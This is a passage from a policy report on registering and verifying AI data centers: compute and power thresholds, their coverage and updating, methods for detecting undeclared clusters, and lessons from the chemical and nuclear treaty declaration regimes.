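| Towns 50 km apart, 400 Gbit/s links | Two | Probably one cluster | One cluster |

The last entry for the proposed rule is uncertain because the rule referred to "data center networking," which might not include a cable between towns. BIS also didn't specify whether the 300 Gbit/s applied to each cable or to all of a machine's cables together, whereas the draft agreement specifies the total. If BIS had counted 8-bit operations, each building would have been reportable by itself, so the choice of number format would have mattered more than the aggregation rule.

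The single-site test was already outdated because training could span several data centers. Scher and Thiergart point out that Google trained its first Gemini models this way. *Data Centers 2026*, from an industry newsletter, describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus, and gives Google's groups of sites around Omaha and Columbus as examples. Epoch AI estimated in spring 2026 that Google's site in Papillion, just outside Omaha, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the order's threshold. With Google's Omaha and Council Bluffs sites included, the estimated total was about 380,000, nearly four times the threshold. Under the proposed rule, Google would have had to check the speed of the links between the sites.

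A rule based on link speed will also become outdated, because researchers are finding ways to train with less communication between machines. The wording "networked to perform workloads together" avoids that problem by describing what the chips do. But it is harder to enforce, because an inspector can measure a link's speed in minutes but would need logs or the operator's cooperation to show that two clusters had worked on the same model. Using both tests makes sense, since the speed test would settle the easy cases and the broader wording would let officials act when they had other evidence.

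### How many sites each threshold would cover

The next table converts six thresholds to H100s at 16-bit precision, assuming 1,000 H100s per megawatt and 40 percent utilization. The figures for 10 MW and 0.1 MW come from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023) and include data centers of every kind, most of which do little AI work.

| Threshold | H100s | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Sites above it |
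|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s (executive order) | 101,000 | 29 days | At least 25 AI sites worldwide |
| 50 MW (EPA reporting bill) | 50,000 | 58 days | At least 34 AI sites worldwide |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (ban in *A Narrow Path*) | 10,100 | 9.5 months | 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW |
| 1 MW (proposed federal energy survey) | 1,000 | 8 years | About 1,400 expected responses, US only |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (license in *A Narrow Path*) | 101 | 79 years | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW |
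| 16 H100s (MIRI's draft) | 16 | 500 years | No estimate |

The first two counts come from Epoch AI's site-by-site estimates as of June 11, 2026. Of the 25 sites above the executive order's threshold, 23 were in the United States, and eight companies owned them. That is consistent with BIS's 2024 estimate of no more than 15 companies. Both of Epoch AI's counts are too low, because its database covered only about 46 percent of the world's AI computing power even in December 2026, after it had added many more sites. The database is most likely to miss sites below 100 MW, so the count for 50 MW is probably the less complete.

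The number of clusters above the highest threshold is also growing fast. When BIS proposed its rule in September 2024, the largest known site had only just reached 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has almost 15 times as many and could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days if every chip worked on the same job. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, enough for nearly 20 clusters at the order's threshold. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

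A threshold that covers dozens of sites instead of one is still manageable. It would be more serious if the dangerous work had moved to sites below the threshold.

### Whether size still tracks risk

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and software engineering falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold annual fall. These figures are only indirect evidence of how large a site someone needs to train a model, because they measure the price of using a finished one and partly reflect cheaper chips. But they matter for sites that run models. If hardware needs fell as fast as Epoch AI's price estimate, a group of AI agents that occupied 101,000 H100s one year would fit on fewer than 8,000 the next.

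The computation needed for training falls more slowly, by about threefold a year according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research estimating that it halves every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold a year. At these rates, it would have fallen 16- to 27-fold in the three years since the executive order. A model that needed 101,000 H100s for 29 days in late 2023 would now need about 3,700 to 6,300, drawing perhaps 4 to 6 MW. Both estimates are a few years old, and Scher and Thiergart warn that progress could speed up once AI does more of the research.

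The largest developers also benefit from better algorithms, and they keep adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The most capable models therefore probably still come from companies with very large sites, even though matching last year's capabilities takes much less computing capacity. A regulator concerned mainly with the leading developers could have raised the threshold to 700,000 H100-equivalents by late 2026 and still covered the five largest known sites, but one concerned with a fixed level of capability should have lowered it to around 5,000. No single threshold can serve both purposes, and the gap between the two widens every year.

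Even for the leading developers, the size of one site is an increasingly poor guide to how much computing they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when the largest single site had around 470,000. About half of OpenAI's computing that year went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce new models. Companies use such experiments to find better algorithms, and many could run at sites well below 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

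Peak speed also understates the growth in what sites can do with trained models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. If the danger comes from the number of agents working at once, a site's size still matters, but measuring it in FLOP/s will miss much of the growth in how many agents the site can run. Size hardly matters if a single copy of a model is dangerous.

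Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a threshold can help. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best of them were six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. It had earlier concluded that new frontier abilities generally become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. For hacking, at least, watching the largest sites might give defenders about half a year to prepare. That could be long enough to fix the most serious flaws in widely used software, but no capacity threshold would keep the ability rare after that.

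### The threshold as a first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as a "filter", meaning a reason to look more closely and not a finding of danger. The article covers the computation used to train a model, which regulators can estimate before training and verify afterwards. A site's capacity is a less direct sign of danger, because the site may never train a large model. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power is used outside the top AI companies, so some large sites would probably be of little interest to regulators.

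One advantage of a capacity threshold is that officials don't have to decide how to count training computation, for which there is no agreed method. Most estimates include only the final training run, while the European Union's AI Act also counts the computation used to generate training data and fine-tune the model. Officials can instead register a building based on the peak speed of its chips, which is the same whatever the chips are doing.

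It's also hard to know how much training compute makes a model dangerous. According to the article, early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, though some researchers think such jumps result from how the tests are scored. A cluster of 16 H100s at 50 percent utilization could reach that figure in about a month. If abilities can appear without much warning, a threshold set just below the level expected to be dangerous will sometimes be too high.

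There is a good case for a low threshold with light duties, followed by a higher one with heavier duties. The first step could be cheap. The proposed federal energy survey would cover US sites above 1 MW, and the agency's estimates of time and wages put the cost of all the responses at about $1.2 million a year. A few more questions, about the number and type of AI chips, how they are connected and who rents the largest block, would raise the cost but rule out most ordinary server halls. Officials could then reserve inspections or license conditions for the few dozen sites that remained. The low threshold would also give them some warning if smaller sites became important.

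### Keeping the threshold up to date

The executive order required the Commerce Department to update its thresholds, but set no formula. BIS expected the updates to "limit the number of additional impacted entities," which suggests it planned to raise them. The proposed FRONTIER Act would have allowed its thresholds only to go up. Raising thresholds would keep the paperwork from spreading to smaller companies, but if the concern is a fixed ability that needs less computing power every year, the thresholds would need to fall.

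A formula could lower the threshold at the same rate as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, the executive order's threshold of 101,000 H100s would fall to 34,000 after one year, 11,000 after two, and the 16 in MIRI's draft after about eight. Long before then, the register would include many universities and small companies. Legislators would have to decide whether the remaining danger justified including them, but adopting a formula would at least make them discuss this in advance.

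Regulators could instead define the threshold as a share of the largest site's computing power. Ten percent of Colossus 2 would be about 148,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the threshold would rise about 3.3-fold a year. This would keep the register short and focused on the largest sites, but a site could drop off it without removing any chips. A relative threshold is therefore better suited to the higher threshold, which triggers inspections.

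Either formula needs regular reviews, because the measurements behind it are uncertain. With the largest sites doubling every seven months, a review every two years would be too slow, and twice a year seems about right. The agency should be able to raise or lower the threshold, but builders need notice of changes. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a site planned below the threshold could open above it if the agency lowers the threshold during construction. That hardly matters if the company only has to file a simple registration form. If it needs a license, the agency could exempt buildings already under construction from design requirements but still apply the rules on security and tenants.

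### What data would settle the question

Most of the evidence so far comes from prices and benchmark scores. Regulators would learn more by recording the computation and cluster sizes used for each model that is first to pass a test of some dangerous ability. They could then measure how long it took someone to match that model on a cluster a tenth of the size. A fixed threshold would work reasonably well if that took five years, but if it took two, as the threefold estimate implies, the threshold would have to fall quickly or apply only to the leaders.

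They would also need to count the threshold's false alarms, meaning sites that register for several years and never host a large training run, and its misses, meaning frontier models trained partly at sites below the threshold. False alarms could be identified from operators' logs, but only developers could reliably report misses, since no single operator sees all of a run that is spread over several companies' sites. Developers could also report how much extra computation it takes to spread a run this way, which would replace simulations with measurements from full-scale training.

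Including some facilities unnecessarily would be tolerable if they only had to file a simple registration form, but less so if they needed a license. Missing relevant facilities would be more serious. If a large share of new frontier models were developed partly at sites below the threshold, lowering it would help only until developers spread their work across smaller sites. Regulators would do better to add up the computing power each developer uses across all its sites.

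## Whether undeclared facilities can be found

Adding up a developer's computing power across all its sites works only if the register lists them all. An operator with something to hide may leave a site off, so the authority needs its own ways of finding unreported sites. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips that are already monitored, getting new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside them. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as the capacity threshold falls, because the other two tasks start from chips that someone already knows about.

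The table gives rough sizes and delays for the main checks, assuming nobody is trying hard to hide the site.

| Check | Size of site it can find | When it can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 50 to 100 MW and above; perhaps down to 10 MW | From land clearing, often a year or more before opening |
| Building and pollution permits | Any site that needs one | Usually before construction, if officials publish them |
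| Electricity records | About 10 MW and above | Soon after startup, or earlier if the site applies for a grid connection |
| Heat images | Large sites with visible cooling | On the next clear satellite pass after startup |
| Purchase and trade records | Many thousands of chips, but no address | Months or years after the sale |
| Whistleblowers | Any size, but small sites have fewer people to report them | Any time from planning onward, or never |
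| Intelligence agencies | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Inspections | Any size, if inspectors have an address | As soon as the country lets them in |

### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

The best open evidence comes from Epoch AI, whose searches often start with a lead from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases. It first learned about Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Its analysts then looked for freshly cleared land in satellite images of Madison County, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The analysts sometimes find one site while looking for another, as when a search for a Meta site in Ohio turned up data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

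Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. In the United States, the generators also leave records, because their diesel exhaust requires an air quality permit. The permit files list the generators and their capacity, and often include the address, the owner and blueprints.

To estimate a site's power, analysts count the cooling units and their fans and apply a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At one Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what the permit implied. The model could in theory be wrong by a factor of two, but where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment, as when Epoch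 AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW.

These error margins apply to sites that Epoch AI has already found. They don't measure how many it has missed, which is what matters for undeclared facilities.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations aren't already known. It gives the example of a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. An authority could check a declared site in the same way, since it would know where to look.

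Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, and say satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s. A site that size can fit into a 2,000-square-meter building, and large cooling towers are unusual on a building that small. Their evidence is an image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. But recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country, and they acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated searches "primarily conceptual at present."

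Cost is another obstacle. Commercial satellite images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so a single set covering Texas would cost more than $10 million. A cheaper approach is to look for new construction in the European Space Agency's free images, which show cleared land and roofs, and buy detailed images only of suspicious sites. This approach would miss chips installed in existing buildings.

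### Coverage in the United States and China

Epoch AI's data center database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It had 86 sites in September 2026 and 96 by late November, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. The database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, so it could be missing anywhere from about a fifth to more than two-thirds of it.

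Most of the missing capacity probably isn't secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The average site in the database has 157 MW of IT power, slightly more than Larkfield, the invented 150 MW site. An authority with a 10 MW threshold would have to look for many sites that Epoch AI hasn't tried to find.

Epoch AI's older GPU Clusters dataset has more than 500 entries, including AI supercomputers, but relies mainly on company disclosures and media reports. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Epoch AI, says the dataset covers about 10 to 20 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance. The newer database covers more computing power with a fifth as many entries, so the number of sites on a list is not a reliable measure of how complete it is.

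Coverage is much better in the United States than in China. Most of the largest sites in the database are American, partly because American permits are much easier to find and partly because American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

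Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much researchers can learn about a data center in China without American-style permits. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first building was running by June 2025. Analysts judged this partly from the color distortions that moving fans leave in satellite images. Another building seemed not to be fully running on March 5, 2026, but was by May 12, so its startup fell within a period of about ten weeks. For a site of this size, observers had over a year and a half of warning before any chips were running.

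Horinger is only a small part of China's total, however. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, of which Horinger's 81,000 would be about 4 percent. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. Some of these may be small or may never have opened, but a researcher using open sources would struggle to find out which.

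### Electricity, heat and trade

A 10 MW data center stands out in a utility's records because its demand is high and hardly changes between day and night. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories have similar demand, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States. At 1 MW the possible sites also include large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, and at 100 kW there are millions of similar customers. Electricity records are most useful together with satellite images, since they can reveal high power use in a building that looks ordinary from above.

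Heat images can show whether machines are running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, published a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin mining company's large data center in Rockdale, Texas. The method's main weakness is that computers that mine bitcoin give off heat just as AI chips do, so officials would need other evidence to tell them apart.

An American agency could demand utility records and permit files that Epoch AI has to search for or do without. For a domestic register with a threshold of about 50 MW, these records would probably be enough to find nearly every commercial site, because it is hard to build one that large without a grid connection or its own power plant. The agency might still not learn who will use a site. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, describes a farmer whose would-be buyers wanted him to sign a nondisclosure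 agreement that didn't name the company behind the offer. The agency could require the company to identify itself, which a foreign government could not do.

Trade records are one of the few checks that work across borders, though they don't show where smuggled chips went. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, but it published this analysis only in September 2026. Its estimates of all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower figure is more than three times what Horinger could hold.

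Ownership data can at least put an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could hardly be bigger than that, but a million chips would fill Larkfield almost 12 times. A chip registry would lower the limit by recording who last held each chip.

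### People who know about the site

Human sources can reveal a site before satellite images show much. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, based on unnamed people familiar with the project, about a planned site of roughly one gigawatt for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. The site wouldn't begin operating until late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan, and an authority would want to check such a report against satellite images, though the images alone wouldn't have shown who would use the building.

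A whistleblower program gives employees a safe way to report an undeclared site, and perhaps a reward. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes such programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knew had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 percent with 200 people and 18 percent with 20. The chance might be much lower in a country that punishes informants' families, so a program would also need to protect or resettle the people who come forward.

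Inspectors could interview staff at declared sites and compare their accounts. An engineer who used to maintain 5,000 chips may know where they went. National intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the host country's permission, but they may not be able to show their evidence without exposing a source. Other governments would then have to decide whether to believe them without seeing the evidence.

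Inspections are the most direct check, and Scher and Thiergart point out that they could start immediately if countries allowed them. But inspectors need to know where to go, so some other check usually has to identify the site first. Ground sensors can help confirm a suspicion, including about an underground site, but they have to be close by, so they are of little use for searching a whole country.

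### How Baker and colleagues combine the checks

Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent "layers" of checks, each of which should eventually be able to detect violations by itself. Three are technical, and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). The researchers consider satellite images and open sources less robust, so they use them only as supplements.

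The verification layers that depend on people could be ready first, since the technical ones still need substantial research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, estimates that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort would include installing special hardware in data centers, which inspectors can do only at sites they know about. The technical layers would presumably help find undeclared sites mainly by showing that chips had gone missing from declared ones. For the next few years, a treaty would therefore depend heavily on people willing to report what they know.

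### Why three checks may be worth less than they seem

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares combined checks to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Suppose an authority uses satellite images, permits and electricity records, and each finds a hidden site 50 percent of the time. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss a site is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent.

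But the holes may line up. Suppose 30 percent of hidden sites are of a kind that none of the three checks can find, perhaps because they are on closed military land. To find half of all hidden sites, each check must then find about 71 percent of the others. The chance that all three miss one of those others is only about 2 percent, but the total chance of a miss is

0.30 + (0.70 × 0.023) ≈ 0.32

The authority would miss 32 percent of hidden sites, more than twice as many as it expected, although each check by itself is as good as before.

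Adding a fourth check with the same blind spot would reduce the chance of a miss only to about 30 percent. A whistleblower program that found half of all sites, including the military ones, would reduce it to 16 percent. The authority should therefore spend its next dollar on a different kind of check rather than on better satellite images. These figures are averages, however. A government that knew which sites the authority couldn't find would choose one of those, and the chance of a miss could approach 100 percent.

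Small clusters are also hard to find because they use ordinary equipment and employ few people. A cluster inside a larger data center is hard to distinguish from the computers around it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Dispersed sites are harder to judge. Each one is small, but finding any of them could expose the whole operation. If an authority had only a 10 percent chance of finding each of 20 sites, and the chances were independent, it would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. If the same blind spot hid all the sites, however, having 20 of them would add little risk of discovery. MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a dispersed training operation secret, but it assumes that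 its proposed agreement is in force, with much more monitoring than exists today.

False alarms also limit the search. If analysts check 20,000 buildings and wrongly flag 1 percent of the ordinary ones, they get about 200 false alarms, even if only one site is hidden. The treaty draft that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book would allow 20 surprise inspections of a country per year, so visiting every suspicious building could take ten years. Electricity records or interviews would have to rule out most of these buildings first.

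### A trial that could settle it

A government could test its search methods against a register it already has. Germany's register, for example, covers data centers from 300 kilowatts. Officials could give a team satellite images, permits and electricity records for one region, but not the register, and ask for a list of every AI site above 1 megawatt. Comparing that list with the register would show what share of registered AI sites the team had missed at each size, how long the others had been open before the team found them, and how many ordinary buildings it had flagged. Officials would have to visit any site that was on the team's list but not on the register, since the register might be incomplete.

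Two teams searching separately could help estimate how many sites both had missed. If one found 40 sites, the other found 30, and 24 were on both lists, the second team found 60 percent of the first team's sites. If it found the same share of all sites, there would be 50 in total. The teams together found 46, so about four would be missing. The estimate would be too low if the same sites were hard for both teams to find, so the comparison with the register is still necessary.

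This would test only how well the teams find sites that nobody is hiding. A harder exercise would include a few sites whose operators had agreed to keep them secret, with the details known only to the referees. Baker and colleagues call for adversarial tests of this kind before governments rely on any of their layers. The referees could publish the miss rate for each size of site without revealing how the hidden sites avoided detection.

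Governments would still have to decide what miss rate they could accept. In 1963 American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over how many yearly inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. According to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by setting its threshold at the smallest cluster size that inspectors could reliably find in a trial. Smaller clusters would then be unregulated, however capable they became.

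## What chemical and nuclear declarations have achieved

Governments that wanted to exchange lists of AI data centers could borrow much of the procedure from two older systems. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, declare chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Countries that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Both organizations send inspectors, and both have been fairly good at checking declared sites but much worse at finding undeclared ones.

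### Which chemical plants have to declare

The convention sorts the most dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and blister agents such as mustard gas, which have hardly any peaceful uses. Many of the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 have ordinary commercial uses. Manufacturers put thiodiglycol in ballpoint ink, for example, but a chemist can also turn it into mustard gas. A fourth class covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

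The table shows the yearly amounts that trigger each duty. Most come from the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* for companies.

| Class | Example | Plant must declare above | OPCW may routinely inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for work on protection against chemical weapons | Same as for declaration |
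| Schedule 2, most toxic | BZ, an incapacitating drug | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
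| Other organic chemicals | Solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 chemicals also need a license in the UK. Before granting one, officials visit the laboratory with government defense scientists, and a police adviser reviews its security. Only 11 organizations received these strict licenses in 2025, while the remaining sites go through a simple registration.

If a plant makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, its government must tell the OPCW by November 1 how much the plant expects to produce, process or use in the next calendar year. Within 90 days of the end of that year, the government must report the actual amount. The UK government (2025) accepts that forecasting a year ahead can be "extremely difficult" for companies, so they can correct the forecast during the year. Plants in the fourth class only have to report past activity.

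Each country has a national authority that collects companies' data under national law, so companies don't deal with the OPCW directly. Canada's *Declarations Regulations (Chemical Weapons Convention)* (2010) give plant operators until February 28 to file a signed declaration on the previous year, which leaves officials about a month to check it and send it to the OPCW. The British authority contacts about 350 organizations a year and runs a secure online database for their answers, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

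Declarations work only where governments have passed the necessary laws. In 2019, 22 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, just 58 percent of members had complete legislation on declarations by plants in the fourth class (OPCW, 2019). This would be less of a problem for an AI agreement at first, because most of the largest clusters are in a few countries.

A declaration for a plant in the fourth class contains fairly little information. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the site's name, address, owner or operator, main activities and approximate number of plants. The declaration gives production as one of three broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A data center register could use similar bands for chip counts, so that operators wouldn't have to disclose exact numbers to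 other governments.

### Inspections of chemical plants

The OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable industrial facilities in 80 countries at the end of 2024, of which 5,072 were large enough for routine inspection. It inspected 200 of them that year. The last column shows how long visiting every facility would take at that pace.

| Class | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Years to visit all |
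|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

Software picks which plants in the fourth class to inspect, partly at random. The host country gets at least five days' notice, and the inspection lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. They can see records only if the country agrees that this would help.

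The treaty also caps inspections for Schedule 3 and the fourth class together. Each year, a country receives at most three plus a number equal to 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a total of 20. Under the same formula, an AI agreement would allow eight inspections a year in a country with 100 declared data centers. That might be enough to keep honest operators careful, but a site that had just passed inspection could expect to go years without another.

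Most of the problems that inspectors found in 2024 were clerical. Inspectors recommended adding information to declarations after 108 of the 200 visits, and three of the plants turned out not to be subject to inspection because their declarations contained errors. About a quarter of the countries that reported on the previous year missed the deadline.

Trade records were much worse. When one member ships a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to another, both report it. In 2023, 567 of the 807 shipments above the reporting threshold (70 percent) had discrepancies. Countries may measure or classify the same shipment differently, so the discrepancies don't necessarily mean that anyone was smuggling. But they are a bad sign for any plan to find missing AI chips by comparing exporters' totals with importers'. Tracking chips by serial number would avoid much of the problem.

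Under the convention, a member with suspicions about any site on another member's territory, declared or not, can request a challenge inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. But no country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, or in 2024. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

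The Chemical Weapons Convention's biggest success was destroying weapons. Eight countries declared stockpiles, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all roughly 70,500 tonnes in the most dangerous category. Declarations made this possible by giving inspectors a figure to check against, but a declaration couldn't show whether a country had left anything out.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

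Nuclear safeguards begin with design information. A country gives the IAEA the layout of each nuclear facility, and inspectors compare it with the building during and after construction. They look for hidden rooms or pipes and decide where to put cameras and seals.

The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. At the end of each period, inspectors calculate how much material is missing:

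material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg, ships 850 kg and counts 446 kg at the end, leaving 4 kg missing. Some plutonium may have stuck to the pipes, or the scales may have been slightly off. A 1 percent error in measuring the receipts would be 9 kg, so accounts alone can't rule out a theft. Cameras and tamper-evident seals reduce the uncertainty.

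Inspectors judge a loss by comparing it with the "significant quantity," the IAEA's estimate of the material needed for one nuclear weapon, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that critics think a weapon could take only one-half to one-eighth as much. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity. It also tries to detect a diversion before anyone could finish a weapon, so it typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

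In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. It reached conclusions about 175 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The other 15 had an outdated type of agreement, meant for countries with little nuclear material, that gives inspectors too few rights to reach a conclusion.

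Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards, even though seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea built them after announcing its withdrawal. The accounting system probably helped prevent diversion, but it may also have encouraged governments to do their weapons work at sites they hadn't declared.

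### Iraq's secret program and the Additional Protocol

During the 1980s, Iraq declared some of its nuclear facilities and hid others. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the declared facilities and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq was trying to enrich uranium elsewhere, including in other buildings at a research center they visited. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council forced it to admit inspectors with much wider powers. With help from a defector and foreign intelligence, these inspectors uncovered a large program that neither Iraq's declarations nor routine inspections had revealed, and that had come close to producing a weapon.

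The safeguards agreements of the time focused on material that countries had declared, and inspectors hadn't overlooked a discrepancy in those accounts. But the agreements gave the agency very little power to look for anything else. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their safeguards agreements.

Under the protocol, countries must also declare:

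- every building on a nuclear site, whatever its use
- uranium mines and mills
- nuclear research that uses no nuclear material
- factories that make equipment such as centrifuges
- nuclear facilities they have closed

Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country, though the government can offer a nearby location if it can't provide access. The additional declarations make a secret program harder to run, because a hidden enrichment plant has to get its uranium and centrifuges from somewhere. The equivalent for AI would be to declare chip factories, server makers and warehouses as well as data centers.

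Even with the protocol, the IAEA has no comprehensive way to search for undeclared sites. Baker concludes that it depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, and that these seem irreplaceable. The IAEA's own inspections then give a tip more credibility than an accusation from a rival government. Reaching a conclusion can take a long time. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements had undeclared nuclear material or activity.

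Baker also points out that the protocol has no known major failures but has hardly been tested. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons program while applying it.

### When Iran had to declare new sites

The main dispute with Iran was about when it had to declare new facilities. Under the original rule, known as Code 3.1, a country had to provide design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new facility, so it could legally spend years building an enrichment plant without telling anyone. In the early 1990s, after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA changed the rule so that countries had to report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it.

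Iran hadn't yet accepted the new rule when an exile group exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Iran argued that it didn't have to declare the plant yet because no nuclear material had arrived. It agreed to the new rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one. The IAEA replied that a country can't change such an arrangement by itself.

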